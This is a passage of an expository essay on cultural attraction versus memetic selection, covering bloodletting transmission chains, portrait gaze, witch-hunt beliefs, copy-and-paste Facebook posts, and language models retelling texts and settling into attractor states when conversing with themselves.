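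Surroundings also seem to affect which colours have names. In their encyclopedia entry *Cultural Attractors*, Claidière and Sperber (2024) cite research suggesting that strong ultraviolet light and nearby lakes or seas may influence whether a language has a separate word for blue or uses one word for blue and green. Their other main example is the dry stone wall, which people build without mortar in many parts of the world. A builder cannot simply copy another wall, because every stone is different, but gravity and the shapes of the local stones lead builders to similar solutions.

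Psychological factors need not be inborn or universal. In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) describe what happens to English words in Hawaiian. Speakers replace *t*, *d*, *s*, *z*, *g* and several other sounds with *k*, because Hawaiian lacks the originals. Many speakers could borrow the same word separately and change it in the same way, but only because they first learned the sounds of Hawaiian from other people. Attraction explains the word's new form but takes the rest of the language as given, including its small number of consonants.

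### How an accidental cut became a cure

In 1799, doctors treating George Washington drained about four litres of his blood, around half of what he had, and he died. Bloodletting was one of the main treatments in Western medicine for centuries. Mercier says historians usually attribute its long use to the prestige of ancient physicians, especially Galen, who recommended it even for patients who were already bleeding heavily. If so, the treatment itself mattered little, and people would have accepted almost anything else Galen favoured.

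Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Mercier tested this explanation in a 2015 study. They first searched anthropological records and found bloodletting in many unrelated cultures, including some that Greek medicine had not influenced. Native Americans did it with small bows and arrows, and people in Australia mostly with stones. The complaints it was supposed to cure also varied. Galen's prestige cannot explain all this, and the treatment's effectiveness is unlikely to explain it either.

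The researchers then ran transmission chains with American participants, most of whom did not believe that bloodletting works. Each participant read a short story set among an Amazonian tribe, did something else for a while, and then wrote the story down from memory for the next participant to read. In two of the experiments, stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common treatments. The kinds of bloodletting that survived best were also the most widespread around the world.

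The third experiment began with a story that contained no bloodletting. A man has a headache that keeps him from hunting a bird he needs for a ritual. He accidentally cuts himself with a stone, and the next day his headache is better. After several retellings, participants in some of the chains had turned the accident into a treatment, so that the man had a headache, cut himself with a stone and felt better as a result. Mercier points out that sick people must often have cut themselves by accident and then recovered, so real stories of this kind could have led to bloodletting in many places.

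A chain isolates attraction well because each version has exactly one successor. No version can become common by prompting more retellings, so any trend must come from the changes people make. For the same reason, a chain can't show how much attraction matters outside the laboratory, where people choose which stories to repeat. The participants also only had to remember a story, not decide how to treat a sick relative. People may turn an accident followed by a recovery into a cure because they expect the events in a story to be connected, whether or not blood is involved. The comparison with other treatments is better evidence that bloodletting has a special appeal.

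Still, the study offers an alternative to one of the memeticists' favourite arguments. If people readily come up with bloodletting by themselves, it could be common all over the world without a long process of copying and selection. A memeticist might instead call it a parasite that evolved to exploit its hosts, because it spread despite harming many patients. People can also abandon the practice despite its appeal, as Western doctors largely did during the nineteenth century.

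Claidière and other colleagues found a similar effect in baboons, which presumably had no theory about what the task meant. A baboon saw four squares light up briefly on a grid of 100 and had to touch the same four from memory. Its answer, right or wrong, became the pattern for the next baboon. The first patterns were random, but the chains drifted towards compact shapes like Tetris pieces, because a baboon that made a mistake was more likely to touch a square close to the others. Once such a shape appeared, it usually lasted, and later mistakes tended to lead back to it.

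### Portraits that look at the viewer

In a 2013 study, Morin looked for attraction in the history of art. People are very sensitive to being looked at, and studies have found that even babies prefer faces that look at them. Morin therefore predicted that where custom left painters free to choose, they would increasingly paint sitters who look straight at the viewer. He tested this on portraits from Renaissance Europe and Joseon-dynasty Korea.

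The direct gaze gradually became more common in both traditions, though plenty of painters still had their sitters look away. Morin also found that modern art books favour the portraits with a direct gaze when choosing which to reproduce. Scott-Phillips and colleagues regard the study as a good test of the theory because the prediction came from what psychologists already knew about eye contact and did not depend on knowing how the portraits had changed.

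The two findings, however, are evidence for different processes. The editors of art books chose among existing portraits without altering the eyes, which is selection in the sense that Sperber illustrated with the grim version of Little Red Riding Hood. The trend among painters could be attraction, if they learned from portraits with averted eyes and then painted direct gazes. But it could also be selection, if they preferred to learn from portraits that already had direct gazes. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing which portraits each painter had studied. Either way, the data support the claim that a widespread preference can shape a tradition over several generations.

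### Telling attraction from selection

Acerbi and colleagues used computer simulations to look for other ways to distinguish the two. They placed 100 items at random in a square, where each point stood for a possible version of something, such as an arrowhead of a certain length and width. In each round, 100 new items replaced the old ones, and each new item started from one of the old ones.

When new items were nearly exact copies with small random errors, the population changed little from one round to the next, but its average wandered around the square over thousands of rounds. Accurate copying alone was therefore not enough for lasting stability. Adding selection, by starting each new item from whichever of two randomly chosen old ones was nearer the centre, kept the population in place. The population was also stable in a simulation with neither accurate copying nor selection, where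 each new item tended to land closer to the centre than the item it came from.

The researchers had built in the pull towards the centre, so the items predictably ended up there. The simulation mainly supports Sperber's point that a long-lived tradition need not be a well-copied one. In a further simulation that combined copying with attraction, accurate copying strengthened the attraction, though one might expect the opposite, since accurate copying could hold items wherever they happened to be. This happened because once items got near the centre, where the pull was more frequent, accurate copies were more likely to stay there.

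The researchers then started every item in one corner to see how populations travelled to the centre. Under selection, populations moved in small steps, and items resembled their sources about equally closely throughout. Under attraction, populations jumped, so items were very unlike their sources at first and much more like them later. In experiments where people pass on made-up languages, learners likewise change the early, disorderly versions a lot and reproduce the later, more regular ones accurately.

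Population size also helped distinguish selection from attraction. In populations of 10, 100 or 1,000 items, the larger ones reached the centre sooner under selection because they were more likely to contain a good example to learn from. Size made no difference under attraction. These tests apply only while a tradition is still changing, and weak attraction could look like selection because it would also move the population in small steps.

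### Does the theory only redescribe what is common?

Some critics say the theory is circular, as Coyne had said of memes. If an attractor is just a form that many versions resemble, calling the happy ending an attractor doesn't explain why so many storytellers use it. Scott-Phillips and colleagues agree that the word explains nothing by itself. They argue that attraction theorists have to name a factor of attraction and make a claim about it that could turn out to be false, just as biologists have to say what makes a particular animal fit.

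Whether this works depends on the case. Morin could cite independent research on eye contact. Scott-Phillips and colleagues' other example is the belief that genetically modified food is dangerous, which they attribute to an intuition that every living thing has an essence that scientists should not tamper with. They admit that this explanation came after the fact. People have many intuitions, so a theorist who already knows that a belief is popular can probably find one to match it. Predicting which of several unfamiliar beliefs people will drift towards would be more convincing.

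Another problem, which Alberto Acerbi and Alex Mesoudi raised in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (2015), is that by 2014 attraction theorists were using "attraction" to cover every kind of cultural change. If selection is a type of attraction, no evidence of selection could count against the theory. Claidière and colleagues had already argued that researchers should stop asking whether attraction or selection explains a tradition, and ask how much of the attraction is due to selection. That question is reasonable, but it is easier to state in Sperber's narrower sense of attraction, in which people change what they pass on. The narrower sense is also the one that matters for Dawkins's proposal, because an idea can be common through selection for its own features or because people keep producing it even without such selection.

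### Prestige and better tools

Gene-culture theorists put more weight on how successful or numerous an idea's holders are. Morin accepts that people use such information, but thinks they weigh it against everything else they know. Someone may trust a friend's taste in pop music except for hip-hop, where they know the friend is biased. Morin argues that prestige or numbers have the stronger influence only when attraction is weak. The fame of older Renaissance painters, for instance, did not stop younger ones from painting more direct gazes than their elders.

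Mercier describes a case where both copying and attraction mattered. Gottfried Leibniz published his calculus before Isaac Newton and had a head start in France. French mathematicians kept his notation, including the long S for an integral, but came to prefer Newton's account of infinitely small quantities. Christophe Heintz attributes this preference to how people think about numbers. Leibniz treated an infinitely small quantity as a thing, and people find it hard to accept that adding one thing to another leaves it unchanged. Newton's version avoided this difficulty and was closer to the later idea of a limit. If Heintz is right, mathematicians copied the symbols, where one choice was about as good as another, and moved towards the concept that made more sense to them. This is only one episode, though, and other explanations are possible.

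Technology is harder for the theory to explain. Attraction brings people back to forms that come easily to them, whereas a good canoe or bow contains improvements that no one person would have thought of. Claidière and colleagues answer that people also improve things by thinking ahead. A fisherman imagines how a hook of a different size would work before making one, so his changes are far from random. They also accept that people sometimes need to copy closely, as when a child learns to tie her shoelaces.

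This explains how people make individual improvements, but the next fisherman also has to preserve them, including those he doesn't understand. In Acerbi and colleagues' simulations, population size mattered under selection but not under attraction, so if Henrich was right about why Tasmania lost technologies, selection probably matters here. The two groups disagree partly because they want to explain different things. Scott-Phillips and colleagues quote Richerson as saying that adaptation to local environments is what cultural evolution is "all about". Attraction theorists are just as interested in features like a sitter's gaze, which may have no effect on anyone's survival.

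The two groups' views have since moved closer together. In their encyclopedia entry, Claidière and Sperber say that researchers now generally agree that attraction and selection can both contribute, but disagree about how much each does and how they fit together. They admit that most studies of attraction have concentrated on evolved features of the mind and neglected other factors that might lead people to the same form. Acerbi (2025), in *Cultural evolution and cultural attraction*, describes more recent work that tests the theory on large collections of folktales and online misinformation, which let researchers study psychological and ecological factors together.

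Claidière and Sperber also suggest uniting the two approaches by treating faithful copying as an extreme case of attraction, in which people change an item so rarely that it stays stable, but just often enough to supply new versions for selection. In the two-form example, the probabilities would move from 0.9 and 0.4 towards 1 and 0. A photocopied chain letter is close to that extreme, while a folktale told from memory is usually much further from it.

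## A narrower claim: witch trials and copy-and-paste posts (2006–2026)

If faithful copying is only one end of a scale, a theory of memes doesn't have to cover all of culture. It only needs some cases near that end, where an idea's own features explain its spread better than anything people gained from it. By the late 2010s, the few remaining defenders of memes had mostly settled for this narrower claim. *The "Thinking Meme" Meme* (2021) observes that the concept had largely disappeared from mainstream social and cognitive science, and names Dennett as a significant exception.

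### How culture became less Darwinian

Dennett himself limited the claim in his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. He argued that early human culture evolved much as viruses do, because people picked up words and habits without understanding them. Later they learned to criticise ideas and design new ones, so natural selection explained less and less of what they produced. He called this change "de-Darwinization".

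*Mental Evolution* describes how he pictured cultural change as a cube. Its three dimensions are how well people understand a change, how much they search for it instead of stumbling on it, and how far somebody directs it from above. Slow shifts in pronunciation belong in one corner and a proof in number theory in the opposite one. Much of culture lies somewhere between. For example, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered by chance, thanks to a crack in a glass slide, that some brain cells respond to lines, but they needed a good deal of expertise to make sense of what they saw.

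Two examples of culture that nobody designed show what the theory can and can't explain. In the nineteenth century, an Aboriginal people in Australia ground the tough spore cases of a fern into flour and cooked it by an elaborate recipe. Mixing in ash was one of the few steps that made the food digestible, but nobody knew which steps mattered. Selection among recipes could explain this without a designer, but the people who ate the food plainly benefited. In copycat suicide, nobody benefits. News of one teenager's suicide seems to raise the risk of others for weeks or months. But the news may prompt people who were already at risk, much as one person's laugh sets off another's, and if so, little is copied. The review itself calls the memetic explanation thin.

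The reviewer thinks Dennett used "meme" too liberally, partly because of what he counted as copying. If someone identifies a song with a phone app and buys the recording, Dennett counted this as passing on a meme, while Sperber would say that hearing the song only triggered the new copy. Dennett also treated two things as the same meme if people judge them similar. People mostly agree about whether two spellings match but disagree about whether two outfits do, so a fashion's success may depend on who happened to notice which resemblance. Such chance cannot produce the well-adapted culture that Dennett wanted memes to explain. The reviewer suspects the theory will always work best where people understand little and copy strictly.

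In *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers* (2018), a commentary on the book, Boudry pressed Dennett on the same point. He used the word "panmemetics" for the view that all culture consists of selfish memes. Dennett replied that he had been trying to distance himself from that view, and that de-Darwinization was largely his answer to Millikan's doubt about whether memes have purposes of their own. He still disliked Boudry's word because it suggested to him that only undesigned culture consists of memes, whereas he counted deliberately designed ideas as memes too.

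### Beliefs that harm the people who hold them

In *Parasites of the mind*, Boudry and the historian Steije Hofhuis took Millikan's doubt as the central challenge and said that talk of selfish memes is vacuous unless someone can meet it. They rejected panmemetics as a "somewhat sinister worldview". They also thought it too easy to call any custom that lowers biological fitness a parasite, since that standard would include birth control. They proposed a smaller class, consisting of systems of false belief that cultural evolution has shaped and that work against the believers' interests. Their example was belief in witchcraft in early modern Europe.

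Hofhuis and Boudry (2019), in *‘Viral’ Hunts?*, set out the case in detail. Between about 1430 and 1750, Europeans killed tens of thousands of people accused of serving the Devil as witches. Fear of harmful magic was much older, but a new cluster of ideas about witches first appeared in the western Alps in the fifteenth century. Witches were said to make a pact with the Devil, who gave them the power to destroy harvests and kill livestock. They were also said to meet at night gatherings called sabbats, to which they could fly from far away. Because witches were thought to act in secret, courts treated witchcraft as an exceptional crime and dropped the usual limits on torture.

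A lone sorcerer is only one suspect, but a court that believes in sabbats assumes that a woman who attended one saw other witches there. Her interrogators demand names, and under torture she supplies them. If the court also believes that witches can fly, some of the names may belong to people in distant villages. In an invented example, each convicted witch names 20 people and the court convicts one in ten of them, which gives a reproduction number of 2. If people believed that only three or four witches met at a time, the number would be well below 1 and the hunt would soon stop.

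That explains how one hunt grows. For the belief itself to evolve, the versions that cause large hunts must also be the ones that reach other towns. Hofhuis and Boudry's main evidence for this is the persecution in and around Trier, in western Germany, in about 1590. It followed years of terrible weather. A boy confessed to visiting the sabbat and described the people he had seen there, and the courts relaxed their standards of proof. Interrogators elsewhere had usually accepted 20 names or fewer, but one suspect here gave 60. The courts burned hundreds of people, including Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had earlier supervised witch trials.

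News sheets, sermons and chronicles spread the story across Germany. Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part, wrote a widely used manual on how to prosecute witches. Large sabbats, child witnesses and weak standards of proof then became prominent elsewhere, and huge trials followed in Ellwangen, Bamberg, Eichstätt and Würzburg. In the province of Holland, by contrast, people who imagined a sabbat at all pictured a small dance nearby with a few witches. Trials there rarely led to more than a few executions, and such small trials got little publicity.

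The historian Brian Levack describes how the belief could pass from one trial to the next. An inquisitor took his questions from a manual, sometimes adding a detail of his own or from the charges in front of him, and the new detail might then enter the next manual. This is closer to copying than most of what people pass on by word of mouth. A suspect under torture agreed to what the inquisitor asked about, so the contents of the confession came from the manual.

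Hofhuis and Boudry argue that nobody designed the result. Heinrich Kramer did try to persuade others to hunt witches with his *Hammer of Witches* (1487), but he mentioned the sabbat only in passing, and a long lull followed. Hofhuis and Boudry suggest that he did not realise how useful the sabbat would be. This is evidence about Kramer, but it doesn't settle what later writers understood, such as Binsfeld, who had seen the Trier trials at close quarters.

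A bigger weakness is that Hofhuis and Boudry chose famous hunts as their evidence, knowing what came after them. To show selection, they would need a list of hunts, large and small, with the beliefs involved in each and the number of later hunts that drew on it. They argue that the belief was too well suited to spreading for luck to explain its success, but they are judging in hindsight an outcome that happened once.

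Margaret Farrell, a doctoral student in the philosophy of science, makes a different objection in Nautilus. She argues that calling the belief selfish merely repeats that it was self-reinforcing, which anyone can see from the torture and the naming of accomplices. She is right about how a single hunt grew. But Hofhuis and Boudry also claim that features accumulated from one hunt to the next because of the hunts they caused, and self-reinforcement alone doesn't imply that. Farrell suggests that many people may have gone along with their neighbours without believing in the witches. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a third of the participants agreed with a group that was obviously wrong about the length of a line. Conformity would help almost any belief spread, though, and Farrell concedes that it doesn't explain why this one did.

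### Did anybody gain?

Scholars have proposed many hidden beneficiaries of the witch trials. The anthropologist Marvin Harris found the system "too well designed" to lack a purpose, and thought the rich had used it to turn the anger of the poor against witches. Others suggested that the trials helped the clergy, helped city elites control the countryside, kept women subordinate, relieved tensions within villages, or made money for the people who ran them.

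Hofhuis and Boudry, following most recent historians, reject all of these as general explanations. The surviving documents show people warning one another about witches, with no sign of another agenda. About a quarter of the victims were men, and women were often among the accusers. Trials were expensive, and the persecutors rarely received the property of the dead. Large hunts made tensions worse, seldom recurred in the same place, and were too brief for communities that hunted witches to have outcompeted those that didn't. Hofhuis and Boudry conclude that if the belief looks designed to spread persecution, and no person or group gained from that, the remaining beneficiary is the belief itself. Witch hunts would then be the kind of case that Dennett's "who benefits?" question calls for.

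The economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ argue in *Witch Trials* (2017) that the trials did have human beneficiaries, the Catholic and Protestant churches, which competed for followers after the Reformation. In their account, ordinary people feared witches, so a church could advertise its power over the Devil by burning people as witches. Where nearly everyone was loyal to Rome, as in Spain and Italy, the Catholic Church had no need to advertise and could suppress its rivals instead.

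To test this, Leeson and Russ collected records of 43,240 people prosecuted for witchcraft in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. They measured religious competition by counting 424 battles in Europe's wars of religion. Germany had the most of both, with 38 per cent of the prosecutions and a quarter of the battles. They found that each additional battle was associated with about 8 per cent more people on trial, while weather, income and the strength of the state mattered little by comparison.

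Leeson and Russ's country totals fit the theory unevenly. Switzerland prosecuted 9,796 people per million inhabitants, far more than any other country, but had only four of the battles. Finland prosecuted 3,550 per million and had no battles, while England prosecuted 326 per million and had 65. Battles are only a rough measure of competition, as Leeson and Russ know, and the Swiss were divided over religion without fighting much about it. Still, the totals make it hard to believe that rivalry between churches explains most of the variation between countries.

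Much of Hofhuis and Boudry's case against hidden beneficiaries, however, does not apply to Leeson and Russ's theory. Hofhuis and Boudry show that persecutors were sincere, but a prince who feared witches could still win followers by burning them. They also point out that Catholics often prosecuted other Catholics. Leeson and Russ expect this, because on their account the trials were meant to impress the public, not to kill members of the other church. They suggest that one beneficiary was the archbishop of Trier, Johann von Schönenberg, who oversaw relatively mild hunts in the lands he already ruled and supported zealous ones where he was trying to extend his authority.

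If he hoped to gain by it, the plan went badly. Hofhuis and Boudry report that the trials gave Trier a reputation as a contemporary Sodom, and that Protestants happily used them to discredit the city. The hunt also killed a man who had run witch trials himself. The case for a belief that spread while harming everyone is strongest here, where the persecution had gone further than was useful to the people in charge.

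Hofhuis and Boudry have good grounds for ruling out a secret common plan, and probably for ruling out profit as the usual motive. They have not ruled out a role for clergy and rulers who gained standing from particular hunts, at least for a while. Leeson and Russ take the popular belief in witches as given and don't explain why it came to include flight and huge sabbats. Those features would have suited a ruler who wanted an impressive trial, so it is hard to separate how they benefited him from how they helped the belief spread.

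The end of the hunts is ambiguous too. Dennett had predicted that harmful habits would grow milder, and Hofhuis and Boudry see something like this from the 1630s, when the worst hunts had provoked resistance and better criticism of the courts. Leeson and Russ attribute the decline to the Peace of Westphalia, which fixed the religion of each German territory in 1648 and left the churches less to compete for. The earlier date slightly favours Hofhuis and Boudry's explanation, but both declines were gradual.

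The argument has continued under the more provocative name of "mind viruses". Writing in Quillette in 2024, Boudry distinguished three senses of the term and mainly defended the Darwinian one, in which blind selection has shaped some beliefs to spread. *The Evolutionary History of Witch Hunting* argues the witchcraft case at book length. The Skeptic's *A search for meming* (2024) is friendlier to memes but objects to the virus metaphor as wrong enough to destroy whatever scientific potential memetics has. The objection has some force, because a virus suggests illness and helpless victims, and the claim that people copy some versions of an idea more than others implies neither. The best measurements of such copying come from mostly harmless material.

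### Posts that people copied by hand

In 2009 Facebook began allowing longer status updates, but it had no button for sharing somebody else's. To share a friend's post, people had to copy the text and paste it into their own update, and many posts asked them to do so. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014), Adamic, Lento and colleagues traced 4,087 such posts through more than 460 million copies, using anonymised data up to October 2011.

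One of the posts, about American health care, said "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and that no one should go broke because they get sick. It asked readers who agreed to post it for the rest of the day. More than 470,000 people posted one early wording exactly, and another 60,000 added "thinks that" to the front so that it followed their name. Business Insider's *Facebook Discovered How Stuff Goes Viral By Analyzing Thousands Of Your Posts* reports a total of 121,605 versions in 1.14 million updates.

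Adamic and colleagues could see who was friends with whom, so they linked each post to the most similar version that a friend had posted earlier. For the health care post, 89 per cent of copies were exact, a little above the roughly 83 per cent needed to keep the invented chain letter's original wording going. Copies also inherited changes from the versions they descended from, such as "the next 24 hours" in place of "the rest of the day". Versions usually drifted further from the original with each round of copying.

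Copy-and-paste posts meet Sperber's conditions for copying better than spoken stories usually do. The clipboard carries over typing errors and pointless phrases without anyone having to understand them, so the resemblance clearly comes from the earlier post. People changed the text mostly where they selected it or added to it. A four-word sequence from the middle of the most popular version survived in 70 per cent of other versions on average, but one at the very end survived in only 50 per cent, probably because people missed the last words when selecting the text or added their own after pasting.

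The study also found people making the same change to a post independently. One post asked readers to copy it and add their place of birth, so nearly every copy involved a change. Many of the resulting posts were still identical, because many people come from the same big cities. Anyone who saw only the finished posts might have mistaken them for copies of one another.

### Popular by luck, popular by wording

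A few versions of each post became enormously popular and most went nowhere. It would be natural to conclude that the winners were better at getting copied. Adamic and colleagues showed that this doesn't follow. They used a model called the Yule process, in which every existing copy is equally likely to produce the next one, and each new copy has a small, fixed chance of containing a change. No version has any advantage. When changes are very rare, the model predicts that the share of versions with exactly *y* copies is:

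1 / (*y*(*y* + 1))

Half of all versions then appear only once, one in ten appears at least ten times, and one in a thousand appears at least a thousand times. The most common versions started early and produced more copies because they already had more. Of the 123 posts with the most versions, 121 fitted a curve of this general kind. Among 876 posts that had spread mainly between friends, the rate of change alone closely predicted how unequal the versions' popularity would be, with a correlation of −0.97.

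Luck can mislead researchers elsewhere in memetics too. One chain letter can displace many others, and one witch-hunt can become the model for later ones, partly because it appeared early and was repeated often. Such luck doesn't explain why a belief has features that help it spread, but it can make an ordinary version look unusually good at spreading.

Within this largely neutral pattern, some wordings did better. Versions containing "paste if you agree" got 2.84 times as many copies on average as versions of the same post without it, and "see how many people" did about equally well. Versions with a dare along the lines of "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who are kind will" averaged about 11 copies, against 7 for versions in general. The dare appeared in 144 different posts, and in 102 of them the person who introduced it had used it before or had a friend who had. People were evidently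 carrying a successful phrase from one post to another. Versions that accidentally included a bit of Facebook's own page, such as the "like" and "unlike" buttons, were only a quarter as popular.

The advantages are probably smaller than they look. The researchers listed the most successful of a great many phrases, and some of those will have succeeded by luck. A phrase may also have spread because the person who added it had a lot of friends. The researchers found most of the posts by searching for words such as "copy" and "repost", so they couldn't compare them with posts that made no request. They also saw little sign of improvements accumulating. Popular versions changed as often as unpopular ones, and posts did not settle on a best wording.

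A successful phrase also doesn't show that a post spread for its own sake. People who copied the health care post were mostly liberals who agreed with it. Conservatives changed it to say that no one should die because the government is involved in health care, and others wrote that no one should go without a beer. Of the 61,979 people who posted a version that wasn't about health care, 93 per cent had a friend who had posted one that was. They changed the wording to make jokes and political points. The dare comes closer to what Dawkins had in mind, since it adds nothing to the message and would work by making readers uncomfortable about not passing it on, though nobody measured whether they felt that way.

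Facebook later added a share button. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) notes that copying and pasting no longer makes sense where people can share a post. Shared posts still compete, but each is a perfect copy, so sharing creates no new versions for selection to act on. Adamic and her colleagues had studied a brief period when people copied text accurately enough for changes to persist but still kept introducing new ones.

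### Blackmore's third replicator

On Facebook, software reproduced the text while people decided what to copy and how to change it. Blackmore has suggested that machines might take over those decisions too. In *Gene and Meme*, she calls genes the first replicator and memes the second, and briefly considers a third, technological memes or "tremes", which would be information that machines copy, vary and select.

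Blackmore sees a long trend in this direction. People once learned a tune by ear and passed on whatever they had picked up. Now they buy or download it, and every copy comes from a stored original, so a scratch on one disc doesn't affect the next. She compares this to animals passing on their genes but not their injuries. Digital storage has made the copying even more accurate. For variation, she points to genetic algorithms, which make random changes to a design and keep the ones that work best. Critics often say that culture can't evolve as genes do because people direct its changes, and she answers that culture is developing ways to produce random ones.

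Dennett ended his 2017 book with a similar thought about artificial intelligence. People had long been coming to understand and direct more of their culture, but he thought machine learning was making some of it Darwinian again, because programs now select designs for reasons that engineers can't explain. He worried that people would no longer understand the things they had made, not that AI would escape their control.

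In these examples, though, a person still decides what counts as success. An engineer who runs a genetic algorithm to design a car body wants less drag, so the designs with less drag survive. Breeders likewise selected dachshunds for the short legs they wanted. A machine can copy, vary and select without producing anything that spreads for its own sake. To spread that way, information would have to affect how often machines copy it in ways that nobody had asked for.

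## Language models as copiers: retold stories and self-copying prompts (2023–2025)

For machines to take over copying from people, as Blackmore imagined, they would have to copy accurately enough. Photocopiers and hard disks do, but it is less obvious that language models do. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that responds to text, called a prompt, with more text, using only the prompt and what it learned in training. The prompt may include a user's request, the conversation so far and any documents that other software has added. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, open files and send messages. When one agent's message becomes part of another's prompt, text passes between models much as stories pass between people.

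How faithfully language models pass on a text depends largely on what they are prompted to do. Models that retell a story change it, often in the same direction every time. But a prompt can also make a model repeat a passage word for word, and the passage can then last through many rounds of copying.

### Retelling a story

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT stories that psychologists had used in transmission chains with people. They asked ChatGPT to shorten each story, then repeated the request twice, each time using its latest summary. They ran five such chains in each of five experiments.

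ChatGPT's summaries kept the kinds of detail that people keep. In a story about a flight to Australia, bad news such as a neighbour with a nasty cold survived better than good news such as a move to business class. The story also mentioned a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her, and ChatGPT mostly chose the worse interpretation of such ambiguous details. In another story, details such as a student's affair with a professor survived better than those such as a missed lecture. A warning that running shoes could cause sprained ankles outlasted a complaint that they might smell.

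Psychologists often explain such preferences in people by evolution, since noticing threats benefited our ancestors, but this can't directly explain them in a language model. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that ChatGPT acquired the preferences from its training text, which people had written and passed on under the influence of the same preferences. ChatGPT's results also differed slightly from people's. In the original study of gender stereotypes, people at first remembered more of the details that broke the stereotype, whereas ChatGPT favoured the stereotype from the first step.

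Most of the change came in the first summary. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result for 116 stories that human volunteers had also retold. ChatGPT condensed each story once and then mostly swapped in synonyms, while 55 to 60 per cent of the concepts in each human retelling were new. One story was about a lonely old man who bores his neighbours with politics while his wife is away caring for a grandchild. By the third human retelling, the wife was staying away because she and her husband fought over politics. All three of ChatGPT's versions began with an older man who was often alone.

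ChatGPT appeared to copy better than the volunteers, but it had the whole text in its prompt, whereas they read a story on one page and wrote it down from memory on the next. ChatGPT's second summary may also have resembled its first mainly because the first was already the sort of summary ChatGPT writes, just as Morin's faulty photocopier makes perfect copies once the pages are completely black.

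### Longer chains

Both of those studies used an early version of ChatGPT, and three steps are too few to show where a chain ends up. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models, starting from 20 human-written texts. They told the models to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. At each step they measured the text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (how rude or abusive it was).

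To look for attractors, they compared each text's score at the start of a chain with its score at the end, and fitted a straight line:

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

Here *s* measures how much the starting score matters. In the story with two endings, it was 0.5. Perez and colleagues call 1 − *s* the strength of the attractor. The attractor's position is *I* / (1 − *s*), the score that a chain would leave unchanged. In the story, *I* was 0.4, so the position is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, the 80 per cent at which the happy ending settled.

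Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and measure. Attraction was weakest when models rephrased a text, stronger when they took inspiration from it and strongest when they continued it. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell almost to zero. On average, GPT-3.5 shortened texts, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them.

Attraction theory predicts this effect of the instructions, because a looser instruction leaves more for the model to supply. Some of the effect also comes from the tasks themselves, since a model asked to continue a text need not repeat any of it, and the original may be gone after one step. But Perez and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed, and more freedom again led to stronger attraction.

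Training can move an attractor. Models given extra training to follow instructions drifted towards shorter and more difficult texts than the same models did before that training. The first step in a chain also predicted the later steps poorly. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B at first wrote less toxic texts than Llama3-8B, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

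Two texts can have the same length and tone and nothing else in common, so these measures capture little about content. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) followed individual facts through 100 steps, using Gemini 3.0 Flash, a much newer model from Google. They wrote a short news report about a city called Riverside that planned to renovate its libraries, and marked 26 details in it. At each step they asked the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran the chain 100 times.

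On average about nine details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Quotations and percentages soon disappeared, as did hedges, such as a councilman's view that the budget was "likely to increase". But the city's name survived in every chain, and sums of money and quantities had half-lives of more than 100 steps. If the rate of loss was steady, each retelling kept them more than 99 per cent of the time. This looks like copying in Sperber's sense, because a model would be unlikely to produce a cost of exactly $4.7 million unless the previous text contained it.

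The degree of certainty, by contrast, was mostly lost. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, but after 100 steps they all averaged close to 4.4, and the gap between the extremes had shrunk by 87.5 per cent. A single chain can therefore copy a few facts accurately while drawing the tone towards an attractor.

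In another of their experiments, emotional language faded, especially morally charged negative emotion. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that ChatGPT retained bad news, but that finding concerned content rather than emotional language, and a summary can report a theft in a flat tone. Newer models may also have different attractors because companies train them differently.

### Two copies of a model in conversation

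What happens in an open-ended conversation depends more on the model than a retelling does, because the model has no original to preserve. In May 2025, Anthropic described such conversations in the system card for its new model Claude Opus 4, a report on tests of the model. Its researchers connected two copies of the model and told them they were free to pursue whatever they wanted.

In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji and nearly empty messages representing silence. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times in each. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji, according to the system card.

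Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had emerged without intentional training. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of tests in which an automated auditor had given Claude a particular task or role. But when the two copies could end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual part began, so the full pattern depended partly on a set-up that kept the conversation going. Feedback may also have contributed. Each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next, so a slight tendency towards warmth or agreement could build up over many turns.

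Nothing could have passed between these conversations. As with contagious laughter, the same behaviour arose separately each time, here because the same model produced both sides. If so, other models should settle into other states, and many do. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a February 2026 post, describes 30-turn conversations that began with prompts such as "talk about anything". Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to start building things. In one conversation they drafted successive versions of a "Growth Contract", a plan for career growth, and exchanged requests for personal details that neither could supply.

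The states also differ between models from the same company. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a digest of later tests by Anthropic, consciousness was the main topic in about 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5's most common topic was the conversation itself, in about half of its conversations. Consciousness was still the most common topic for Opus 4, but at about 35 per cent, far below the original figure, perhaps because the later tests assigned each conversation a single main topic.

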